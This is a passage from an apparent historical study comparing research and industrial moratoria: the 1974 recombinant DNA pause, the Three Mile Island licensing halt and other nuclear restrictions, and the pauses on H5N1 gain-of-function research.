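No one knows how many laboratories could have done the deferred experiments. The Berg letter mentions only "several groups" with plans to splice DNA from new sources. The Asilomar guest list gives a rough idea of the number, but it included lawyers and virologists, and Berg had chosen the guests. The number was also growing, because the 1973 method was easy to copy.

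The claim that the pause was universal is least convincing outside the open scientific world. The letter addressed scientists everywhere, but Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that before the conference the Soviet Union had started a secret programme, FERMENT, to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. It is not clear whether its scientists did any of the deferred experiments during the seven-month pause, and nobody at Asilomar could have known. On the last day, a spokesman for the Soviet delegates said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

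Western Europeans were suspicious too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague say that the Americans would probably go on exploiting their early results while a moratorium kept others out. Weissmann did not vouch for the charge. But in November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. The letter did not mention patents, so the application did not breach it. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks.

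### Why scientists stopped

The pause held largely because the letter asked little of researchers. Niels Jerne, who chaired the council of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), told a magazine in August 1974 that his laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into a bacterium was "entirely harmless". The plan did not defy the letter, because human genes fell into the third group. A sceptic could often respect the pause by working on something else for a few months. The influenza researchers who paused their own work in 2012 followed this model, while the 2023 open letter on AI asked companies to stop their central activity.

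Sincere concern prompted the appeal and clearly moved some scientists to make real sacrifices. Mertz had the materials to become the first person to clone a gene and chose not to try. But not everyone shared that concern. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson, who had dealt with real epidemics of intestinal infection, thought the letter pompous, and Watson wanted the pause over within months. Concern alone would not have kept such people to the pause, so the field's small size must also have mattered. The signers were among its most eminent figures, controlled important materials, and sat on the committees that judged other people's work.

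Pressure from funders probably mattered less during the pause than it did later. NIH funded most of this research, and the letter asked its director to set up a committee, so a researcher who ignored the appeal risked annoying the main source of grants. NIH's power to withhold support became explicit only with the guidelines. *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's *Proceedings* helped by publishing the appeal, but historians do not credit journals with enforcing it.

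Fear of legislation explains the vote at Asilomar better than it explains the pause. The lawyers spoke three days into the conference, and the bills in Congress came two years later. Before the conference, scientists worried more vaguely that the public might stop trusting them, and not all of them thought a pause would help. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, feared that the debate would alarm people and lead to harmful restrictions on research in general.

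### The insulin breach of 1977

The guidelines NIH issued on 23 June 1976 were a much larger undertaking than the pause. They sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, the second of which required strains of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

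Axel Ullrich, a young researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene in January 1977. According to Yi, he thought that his plasmid, pBR322, had approval and did not realise that NIH still had to certify it. The mistake may have been innocent, but after discovering it on 4 February the laboratory kept working with the clones until early March, long enough to show that one contained insulin sequences. It destroyed the clones only later.

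The laboratory then published the result in *Science* using a different plasmid, which NIH had certified only three weeks before the experiment was complete. The timing led some people to suspect that the work had not gone as described. An observer who studied Boyer's laboratory in this period reported that among the young scientists racing for the insulin gene "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

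This breach of the guidelines came two years after the pause had ended. The Berg letter would have required only careful thought before joining rat DNA to a plasmid.

| | Pause, 1974–75 | NIH guidelines, from 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was covered | Scientists everywhere | Laboratories with NIH funding, and others that chose to follow |
| What they had to do | Defer two types of experiment | Use the containment and certified organisms set for each type |
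| Penalty | Disapproval of colleagues | Possible loss of funding |
| Known breaches | None | UCSF, 1977 |

The guidelines applied to more work for much longer than the pause did, and certification dates gave investigators something to check a notebook against, so this doesn't show that scientists keep promises better than rules. The breach took about seven months to become public, as long as the entire pause lasted.

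Commercial pressure had also grown. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to sell products of gene splicing, and teams at UCSF and Harvard were competing with it to clone insulin. This fits Collingridge's argument that control becomes harder as investment builds up, although one breach is too little evidence to separate the effect of money from that of more complicated rules. Work with the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory. Genentech lawfully avoided this requirement by building an artificial insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way.

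### A city imposes its own pause

Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory for genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, welcomed a quarrel with the university. The city held a hearing on the plan in the summer of 1976 that lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium on the experiments and set up a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

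This moratorium was also anticipatory, since nothing had gone wrong at Harvard or MIT. But outsiders imposed it on researchers who had already had their own pause and wanted to work. A building proposal, newspaper coverage and a mayor skilled at attracting publicity had alarmed the public, even though there had been no accident. The case is an exception to the idea that anticipatory pauses begin while the public is paying little attention.

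The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. It then recommended rules very close to NIH's, which the city enacted. The board's members were residents with no careers at stake, yet they ended up near the scientists' position, perhaps partly because NIH had already finished its rules when the board began. Cambridge's pause therefore changed who had authority over the work much more than it changed the precautions.

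Other towns considered restrictions, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills, none of which became law. One bill proposed fines of up to $50,000 and prison terms for breaking the guidelines. The debate over regulation had come to take up much of Berg's time.

### Seven months, four years and four decades

The pause lasted seven months for most of the work it covered, but much longer for some of the tumour-virus experiments that had prompted it. The 1976 guidelines allowed American researchers to clone animal-virus DNA only under the strictest containment, and few had access to a laboratory that provided it. In December 1977 a British scientist told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing studies that US researchers could not do because they lacked the required facilities. NIH eased these limits in December 1978, almost four and a half years after the Berg letter.

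The guidelines lasted far longer than the pause, but they became less strict. NIH did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By then it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. Fredrickson found parts of the Asilomar consensus still in the guidelines in 1991. The guidelines still existed when Grace wrote in 2015, 39 years after NIH first issued them, but they placed few constraints on research.

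Pressure to relax the rules came partly from growing scientific evidence that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. A workshop in January 1978 also concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than working with the virus. Rivalry between countries added to the pressure. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO's advisers pressed NIH to loosen its rules while France drafted easier ones, then urged European governments to match each American relaxation so that their scientists would not fall behind. The committee and the framework fit the prediction that rules outlive the alarm, but the costly precautions disappeared within a few years, even though no government repealed anything.

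### If the danger was never there

By 1995 even Berg and Singer accepted that the people who had seen no risk were right. Scientists had done millions of experiments by then, with no documented harm to public health. Watson had reached that view much sooner, and in 1977 he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and said scientists should be ashamed of it. When Berg was asked on television that March whether he had regrets, he said that the moratorium had been right at the time and that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again, though in later life he was proud of it.

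Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later safety record, because the participants could not have known it. That is a fair defence of the decision, but whether a pause was the best response to their ignorance depends on what they learned or were able to prepare during the seven months.

Scientists learned rather little about the hazard during the pause. Anderson and a colleague brought evidence to Asilomar that the laboratory strain seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, but most of the reassuring evidence came later, from experiments done under the guidelines. Scientists at a 1977 meeting concluded that the strain could not be turned into an epidemic germ. EMBO's tests, complete by 1980, found that none of the recombinants tried was as infectious as the DNA of the mouse virus used to make them. Several people at Asilomar realised that the pause had stopped the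 experiments most likely to show whether it was necessary.

Scientists made better use of the pause in developing precautions. Before it, they had no agreed way to match an experiment to a level of containment, and the idea of using deliberately weakened bacteria and viruses gained wide support only at the conference. If the hazard had been real, these measures would have given some protection that experiments begun earlier would have lacked. Critics can reply that scientists might have developed the same precautions while continuing to work. Half a century later, Baltimore still thought that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did".

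## Nuclear power: restrictions before and after Three Mile Island

The utilities waiting for reactor licences in 1979 had far more money at stake than the biologists of 1974, and several petitioned for their cases to resume. They waited because they could not lawfully start a reactor without a licence. The halt after Three Mile Island is therefore much better evidence of how long a moratorium begun after an accident lasts than of how willingly people comply with one.

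California and Austria restricted nuclear power before the Three Mile Island accident, and Switzerland and Germany did so after later accidents. Restrictions begun on hypothetical hazards can therefore be compared, within one industry, with those begun after accidents.

### A small failure that destroyed a core

The accident began early on 28 March 1979 with a pump failure, according to Claims Journal (2019). The steam generators could no longer remove heat from the reactor, which then shut down automatically. But reactor fuel stays hot after a shutdown, and a stuck valve let out the water that should have cooled it.

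Engineers had mostly prepared for a break in a large pipe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) own history, the agency and the industry had expected any serious loss of coolant to start that way. At Three Mile Island, a minor mechanical fault destroyed the core after the operators made it much worse. Small faults and confused operators could occur at any plant, so the NRC had a reason to look beyond Three Mile Island.

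The accident did little physical harm but much greater financial harm, because the wrecked reactor, Unit 2, never ran again. The public also reacted strongly. The BBC's *Fragile future for US nuclear power* calls the timing a major factor, as *The China Syndrome*, a film about a safety problem at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier.

### The licensing pause, March 1979 to August 1980

The first request for a halt came the next day and was far broader than the eventual pause. The Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, a Pennsylvania group, asked the NRC to suspend the operating licences of all pressurised-water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island. An NRC director notified reactor owners of the petition that November in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (Denton, 1979). The NRC never ordered such a shutdown, but in the spring of 1979 it did require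 reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of those at Three Mile Island, to stay shut until their owners had made some urgent changes.

The halt on new plants began as a practice and became formal policy on 4 October 1979, when the NRC's five commissioners voted unanimously for an interim policy statement. A memorandum by the agency's secretary, Chilk (1979), in *Discussion of Procedures for Commission Review of License Applications and Interim Statement*, records the terms. The agency would issue no new licences unless the commissioners acted, but its staff could continue to review applications and present evidence at hearings. The statement also governed applicants' petitions to resume.

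Congress considered and rejected its own moratorium. In May, Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts proposed a six-month halt to construction permits, which utilities need before they start building. A press report, *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*, named six reactors in four states that the halt would delay. A spokesman for Boston Edison, the majority owner of one of them, called the idea "silly" and said its backers were looking for votes.

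The Senate voted down a six-month halt by 57 to 34, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Power* (1979). On 29 November the House rejected a later Markey amendment by 254 to 135. The League called the amendment partly symbolic, because the NRC had already stopped issuing permits, and estimated that it would have affected at most eight plants.

President Carter had meanwhile appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October the Kemeny Commission considered three versions of a temporary halt to construction permits. Kemeny (1979) explains in *Supplemental Views* that the version it discussed most would have lasted until the president and Congress had had time to consider the results of all the official investigations. Six members voted for it, one short of the seven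 it needed, while four voted against and two abstained. Four members, including Kemeny, also supported a stronger version.

Eight of the twelve commission members voted for at least one of the three proposals for a halt, but none won a majority because members could not agree on the criteria. An accident can create support for a halt without producing agreement on its purpose or when it should end.

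On 5 November the NRC announced a freeze on both operating licences and construction permits. Carl Walske, president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, objected that it threatened "an open-ended delay". In his statement, now in the NRC's files, he also argued that the Kemeny Commission had rejected a moratorium for this reason. Kemeny's own account does not support this claim. He said the commission had failed to agree on criteria, for complex reasons, and he regretted the result.

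Carter responded to the Kemeny report on 7 December. He noted that licensing decisions belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency. In a passage the NRC later quoted, he endorsed its plan to pause while "putting its house in order". He urged it to finish within six months.

The NRC restarted licensing in two stages. In February 1980 it ended the pause on licences for fuel loading and low-power tests, while its list of safety reforms was still under review. According to an NRC letter, the commissioners approved these licences for three units to avoid unnecessary delays. In August the NRC issued the first full-power licence since the pause, for the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia, about two months after Carter's deadline.

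The pause therefore lasted eleven or seventeen months from the accident, depending on the end date used (see the first section), and less than five or about ten months from the vote of 4 October. Counting from the accident is better for comparing the pause with other moratoria, because plants stopped receiving licences in March, before there was a policy statement.

### Who had to comply

To enforce the pause, the NRC only had to withhold licenses. It did not need to persuade utilities or monitor their promises, because a utility could hardly hide a running reactor. The pause depended mainly on the compliance of the five commissioners, who had all voted for it.

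This made compliance complete, but the pause covered few plants. By the industry's count, seven units were waiting for operating licences in November 1979, and a handful of others were close to getting construction permits. The pause did not apply to the roughly 70 reactors already licensed to operate, and it did not stop construction at plants that had permits. A late-1978 Nuclear Regulatory Commission status report listed 86 plants under construction.

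According to the same report, the NRC then expected to issue 14 operating licences during the 1979 and 1980 fiscal years. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists five low-power and two full-power licences for the calendar years 1979 and 1980. The pause probably accounts for several of the missing licences, but it cannot account for the whole shortfall, because the two periods are offset by three months and construction often falls behind schedule.

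Delay could cost as much as half a million dollars a day, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Regulatory Reform Arrives at the NRC* (1981). At that rate, a seventeen-month delay would cost the owner of a finished plant about $260 million. The delays continued after the pause ended, because the NRC kept many of its staff on safety reviews. In 1981 eleven nearly complete plants still had no licence.

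By then political pressure had shifted towards faster licensing. In May 1981 the NRC removed one stage of appeal against decisions to issue operating licences, and Congress was considering bills that would let plants start before the public hearings on them. The Environmental Law Reporter attributed most of the delay to the agency's staff, but many of the reforms restricted citizens who challenged licences. Two years after the accident, Congress was more concerned about the delays caused by caution than about the danger that had prompted it, which is close to what Downs's attention cycle predicts.

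### What the pause left behind

After the accident, according to its own history, the NRC:

- set stricter requirements for training, testing and licensing operators, and promoted simulators and better control rooms
- stationed at least two of its inspectors at each plant site
- opened an office to study malfunctions across the industry
- paid for research on small failures that could lead to large ones

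The NRC could not force a state to help plan an evacuation, so a governor could use the emergency-planning rule to obstruct a plant's licence by refusing to take part. New York refused to help plan for Shoreham, and the owner eventually agreed not to run the plant in return for concessions. Massachusetts refused to help plan for Seabrook, which is just across the state line in New Hampshire.

In 1988 the NRC adopted what it called a "realism rule". It would assume that state officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency, and assess the utility's own plan on that basis. This kept the safety requirement in place but made it much less likely to stop a plant. Seabrook got its licence in 1990.

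According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, federal regulators also kept the authority to demand design changes at plants already under construction, and they used it broadly after the accident. In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to set clearer limits on such demands. The rules have therefore lasted for decades, as the theory predicted, though with changes.

### The decades without new reactors

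The United States went more than thirty years without starting a new power reactor. The moratorium does not explain this gap, although it is sometimes given as the cause. The NRC was issuing licences again in 1980, and utilities ordered no reactors for decades after that even though no federal rule prevented it.

The Energy Information Administration's yearly counts show when the decline began:

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licences |
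|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–73 | 124 | 7 | 43 | 30 |
| 1974–78 | 41 | 46 | 69 | 32 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 1980–84 | 0 | 54 | 0 | 19 |
| 1985–89 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 28 |

Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and two in 1978, so orders had fallen 95% before the accident at Three Mile Island. After the accident, utilities went on finishing plants they had already begun. The number of reactors licensed to operate rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990, and nuclear power's share of US electricity rose from 11% to 19%.

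According to Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The federal figures are similar, with 53 of 124 cancellations (43%) before 1979. Koomey and Hultman also wrote in a 2011 post, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...*, that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

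They give several causes that had little or nothing to do with the accident:

- **Demand.** Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 cut growth to about 3%. Utilities aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but from 1976 to 1984 they had between 30% and 41%.
- **Interest rates.** Rates peaked at about 20% around 1980. This is especially hard on a plant that takes ten years or more to plan and build. A dollar borrowed at 8% grows to a debt of $2.16 in ten years, and at 18% to $5.23, although inflation offset part of the difference.
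- **Construction.** Companies rushed to build larger reactors before they had learned from the earlier ones. Some started with as little as 10% of the design complete.
- **Competition.** A federal law of 1978 opened the way for independent power producers, so utilities had alternatives to building large plants themselves.

Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, none of which had a reactor accident comparable to Three Mile Island. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident raised costs and delayed some plants. They conclude that the other factors together did more to prevent new orders, but that nobody will ever know exactly how much each contributed.

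Their 40% figure is inconclusive because it does not account for how many projects remained to cancel. Dividing each year's cancellations by the number of reactors on order but not yet licensed for full power gives an average of about 6% a year for 1974–78 and 12% for 1980–84. An unfinished project was about twice as likely to be abandoned in a given year after the accident as before it. The accident may have caused some of that increase, but interest rates peaked at almost the same time, and these counts are not enough to separate their effects.

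The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* takes the opposite view from Koomey and Hultman. It dates America's turn away from nuclear power to the accident, and argues that the NRC's new rules sharply raised costs and ended new construction for most of three decades.

The best evidence for this view concerns reactors that were under construction at the time of the 1979 accident and later completed. Pielke cites a 2016 study by Lovering and colleagues, who found that the median cost of these reactors was 2.8 times that of earlier plants. Pielke traces the difference to physical rework, not financing, so high interest rates cannot explain it. But costs were already rising quickly before 1979, so the comparison with earlier plants also includes that trend. Isolating the accident's effect would require similar plants that escaped the new rules, and the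 United States had none.

Industry sources also cite several causes. The trade magazine POWER attributes the delay or cancellation of 100 units by 1983 to weak demand forecasts, financing problems, state certification and competition from coal, as well as the accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the lack of construction starts between 1977 and 2013 mainly to cheaper gas and earlier delays.

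The accident probably led to the cancellation of some unfinished projects and made others much more expensive. But it is a weak explanation for the decades without new orders, because orders had almost stopped before the accident and utilities had little reason to place more while they had so much spare capacity. Counting those decades as part of the moratorium would lengthen it from seventeen months to more than thirty years.

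### Restrictions that came before the accident

According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Rhode Island restricted nuclear construction in 1974 and California did so in 1976, and a primary reason was the lack of a federal waste repository. California's law forbids new nuclear plants until a state commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. The legislature passed the law days before a referendum in which voters rejected much stricter limits by about two to one.

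Lawmakers passed the law in anticipation of harm, though the industry's reputation had already suffered. Koomey notes that a fire had broken out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and that three General Electric nuclear engineers had joined antinuclear organisations. But lawmakers tied the restriction to waste, a problem that safer reactors could not solve.

This choice also helped the law survive in court. Two utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed that radiation safety was a federal matter, but upheld the law because California could refuse new plants on economic grounds, including the unknown cost of dealing with the waste. A state moratorium openly based on the danger of accidents would probably have failed.

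California's law was still in force in 2026, after fifty years. It exempted plants already under way, including Diablo Canyon. In 2022, legislators voted to keep Diablo Canyon running beyond its planned closure but left the restriction on new plants in place. For most of those fifty years, almost nobody wanted to build a reactor anywhere in the United States, so the state gave up little by keeping the law.

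Austria had finished its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when the government asked voters in November 1978 whether to start it. They voted no by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power.

In December parliament banned generating electricity by nuclear fission. This was a ban rather than a moratorium from the start, because it had no date or condition for ending. An attempt to reverse it failed in 1985, and in 1999 Austria put the prohibition into a constitutional law, which was still in force in 2026. The owners never started the plant. Austria is therefore evidence that an anticipatory restriction can come after heavy investment, although one idle plant is a much smaller interest than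 an established industry.

### Restrictions that followed accidents abroad

In September 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, about 54.5% of Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants. On the same day, a majority rejected a proposal to phase out the existing reactors. An accident can thus lead people to support a temporary limit, even years later, when they would not accept a permanent one.

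The moratorium was an amendment to the federal constitution that barred the authorities from licensing new plants. As in the United States, compliance depended on the licensing authority rather than on companies' goodwill. Switzerland's five existing reactors kept running. The moratorium expired on schedule in 2000, and voters rejected an extension in 2003. By 2008, power companies had applied to build three new reactors.

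The government suspended those applications in March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Voters approved a law in 2017 that has banned new plants since 2018. In August 2025 the government proposed to lift that ban.

Germany reacted to Fukushima more drastically. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month suspension of her government's recent decision to let reactors run longer. The next day she and the leaders of the states with reactors agreed to take the seven oldest offline for the same three months. State ministries then ordered the shutdowns.

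The utility RWE shut down its Biblis A reactor as ordered, but sued. In 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the orders for the Biblis plant were unlawful, partly because the ministry had not given RWE a proper hearing. By then parliament had closed the plant permanently.

Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident, although they had no fault that needed repair. In May 2011, the government's reactor safety advisers found German plants better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. But an ethics commission recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade, and parliament voted in June to close eight reactors immediately and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of an energy crisis.

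Most of this policy already existed in Germany in a 2002 law that provided for a phase-out, which Merkel's coalition had postponed only months before Fukushima. This supports Kingdon's point that a crisis most helps people who already have a solution. Germany's phase-out also counts against the prediction that a mature industry will face only a narrow moratorium, although the government later agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation.

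### Trigger or legal form

| Restriction | Trigger | Legal form | Length | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1976 | Fear, mainly about waste | State law that ends when a disposal method exists | 50 years so far | In force |
| Austria, 1978 | Fear, with a plant ready to start | Ban by ordinary law, constitutional since 1999 | 48 years so far | In force |
| United States, 1979 | Three Mile Island | Agency policy during a safety review | 11 months for low power, 17 for full power | Over since 1980 |
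| Switzerland, 1990 | Chernobyl | Constitutional amendment with an end date | 10 years | Expired in 2000; a later ban is in force |
| Germany, 2011 | Fukushima | Three-month orders, then a phase-out law | 3 months, then permanent | No power reactors running |

Both anticipatory restrictions have lasted much longer than the American pause, so a restriction can last without an accident to prompt it. But the table does not show that restrictions last longer because they are based on hypothetical hazards, since their terms also differed. The California and Austrian restrictions had no end date, while the NRC promised to end its pause after a review and the Swiss amendment had a fixed end date. Each restriction lasted about as long as its wording suggested, except in Germany, where parliament replaced the original measure.

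Comparing restrictions that share a trigger helps separate the two explanations. The Three Mile Island accident led to a seventeen-month licensing pause and kept the undamaged Unit 1 out of service for more than six years. The owner had shut Unit 1 for refuelling before the accident, and restarting it required its own NRC approval, which came in 1985 after separate proceedings.

Four state laws that restricted new reactors in roughly similar ways each lasted for decades, whether they passed before or after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Oregon voters approved a law in November 1980 that requires both a federal waste repository and a statewide vote before anyone can build a reactor. It resembles California's earlier law, and both were still in force in 2026. Wisconsin adopted similar conditions in 1983 and kept them until 2016. Montana's requirement for a public vote dates from 1978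 and lasted until 2021.

Legal form therefore explains more of the difference in length than the trigger does, though there are few cases and their politics also differed in many ways. The trigger may still influence which form people choose. After an accident, a regulator has something specific to investigate and can end a pause when it reports its findings. People worried about waste that will stay dangerous for thousands of years may instead set a condition that nobody can meet soon. Even so, the accident did not settle the choice in Germany in 2011. A three-month pause began in March, and in June a new statute closed the same reactors permanently under the same chancellor.

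## Pathogen research: one field paused with and without an accident

The nuclear restrictions differed in legal form, country and decade as well as in trigger, so it is hard to tell how much the trigger mattered. Research on dangerous pathogens allows a closer comparison because the field went through three pauses in thirteen years, with NIH as a major funder throughout. The 2012 pause began without an accident, the 2014 pause followed several laboratory lapses, and the 2025 suspension followed a pandemic whose origin is still disputed.

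### Two ferret experiments

In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but more than half of the nearly 600 known to have caught it by early 2012 had died.

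The US government first tried to restrict publication rather than the experiments. On 20 December 2011 it asked the two journals concerned to print only the main conclusions and leave out details that would let others repeat the work, according to Nature's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). It was acting on advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal committee that did not want terrorists to have those details.

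A month later, on 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research into avian flu transmission (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012, *Pause on avian flu transmission research*). A new research capability prompted the pause, rather than an accident.

The pause was narrow. The signers agreed not to try to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They would also stop experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). They kept testing how easily natural strains spread, so most flu research carried on.

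### Buying time

Lab Manager's *Scientists Voluntarily Pause Controversial Research* quotes the signers as writing that governments needed time to find solutions and that scientists needed to explain the work's benefits and safety measures. Explaining the benefits is a different aim from finding out whether the experiments should continue.

Fouchier acknowledged another motive in an interview the same day. He and the other initiators were worried that a government might stop the research, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. The heads of NIH and of its infectious disease institute, NIAID, which had helped pay for the experiments, praised the pause.

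Veterans of the recombinant DNA debate disagreed about how closely the pause in bird flu research resembled Asilomar. In NHPR's *Scientists Debate How To Conduct Bird Flu Research*, Paul Berg saw "an amazing similarity". Maxine Singer pointed out that Asilomar had dealt with experiments that scientists had not yet done, while the worrying flu viruses already existed. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow, who had been at Asilomar, thought the flu researchers had agreed to the pause "grudgingly" and only after a public outcry.

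The complaint that the researchers used the pause to justify themselves is largely fair, because they had announced that they would. But they also won some of the arguments. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva backed full publication and advised extending the pause on experiments. The NSABB reversed its advice in March, after the researchers revised their papers, and both papers were in print by June. The pause on experiments, which was supposed to last 60 days, continued for months after the restriction on publishing ended.

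### Sixty days that became a year

By October the three men who had started the pause wanted it to end. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, argued that experienced professionals had by then analysed the risks carefully. They also reported that Dutch advisers were satisfied with the enhanced level 3 containment that Fouchier's laboratory already had, while Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest, for H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently between people. If the pause had continued until every country agreed, it might never have ended.

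Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues announced the end of the pause on 23 January 2013 in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, writing that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The pause had lasted 369 days, about six times as long as planned. Laboratories in the United States and US-funded laboratories abroad were to wait for American rules, which came on 21 February, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

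Kawaoka also argued for resuming on the grounds that the "risk already exists in nature", according to Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*. He said the ferret strain had needed only nine mutations, two of which were already circulating in wild viruses. If so, knowing the dangerous mutations could help people watch for them. But a wild virus that still needs seven mutations is a less immediate danger than one in a freezer that has all nine, so the argument supports surveillance better than it supports making more such viruses.

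Nobody is known to have broken the pause. The evidence for this is about as good as the evidence for 1974 and has similar weaknesses, since no inspector checked. The 39 signatures are also an imperfect measure of how much work stopped, because many signers may have had no experiment of this kind to stop. The researchers behind the two ferret papers clearly did give something up. The pause also depended on researchers who had not signed, who had to choose to respect it.

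The pause did little to change what the researchers wanted to do. In August 2013, seven months after restarting, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun infecting people in China that spring.

### Three lapses in one summer

In June 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, sent anthrax bacteria to less secure laboratories after a treatment that was supposed to kill them. On 13 June someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate that should have been sterile. The CDC first announced that as many as 75 of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, but none of them fell ill.

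On 1 July a scientist clearing out a cold room on NIH's campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. Two still contained live virus. By international agreement, only one laboratory in Atlanta and one in Russia may keep smallpox.

On 11 July the CDC disclosed a third lapse. Its influenza laboratory had sent government poultry researchers a sample of a mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1. The researchers identified the contamination on 23 May, but the CDC's leaders didn't learn of it until about six weeks later.

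The CDC closed the anthrax and influenza laboratories involved and stopped all transfers of biological material out of its laboratories at the two highest containment levels. The moratorium on transfers closely matched its trigger, because faulty transfers had caused two of the lapses. Within weeks the agency began to lift the moratorium one laboratory at a time, as each passed a safety review.

The reviews did not fix the underlying problem. In December 2014 a CDC laboratory sent material that may have contained live Ebola virus to a less secure laboratory. The agency monitored a technician for three weeks, and the technician stayed healthy.

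### From careless transfers to gain-of-function research

On 17 October 2014 the government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. NIH said it was reassessing the work because of that summer's lapses.

None of the lapses had involved an experiment of this kind. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, and the smallpox vials were older than genetic engineering. The contaminated flu sample was closer, because the pause covered H5N1, but the mistake was in handling the sample, not in enhancing a virus. Federal funding for anthrax research continued.

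In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, whose members were scientists critical of gain-of-function research, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, cited the three lapses as a reminder that even the best laboratories make mistakes. It called for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a credible assessment of the risks and benefits. The lapses were evidence that such mistakes happen, but not of how much damage an escape would do, which was the two sides' main disagreement.

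A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied within weeks that researchers could work with dangerous pathogens safely and that extensive rules already applied. This fits Birkland's point that both sides can use an event. The accidents drew attention to the critics' arguments, but few virologists seem to have changed their minds.

### Twelve months that became thirty-eight

NIH first counted 18 affected projects, and later 21. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said the agency had exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some exemptions came quickly, and by December 2014 NIH had cleared work to develop mice that could catch MERS, which researchers needed to test vaccines and drugs. For nearly half the projects, then, the pause was much shorter than its official length.

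Studies of natural strains could continue unless researchers had reason to expect that the work would make a virus more dangerous. The government also asked everyone doing the restricted research, "federally funded or not", to pause voluntarily, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. No one measured how many privately funded researchers paused their work.

Kawaoka, who had existing grants, cooperated with the voluntary part of the pause but did not promise to stop all his work at once. He told NPR that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about experiments under way (*U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research*, 2014).

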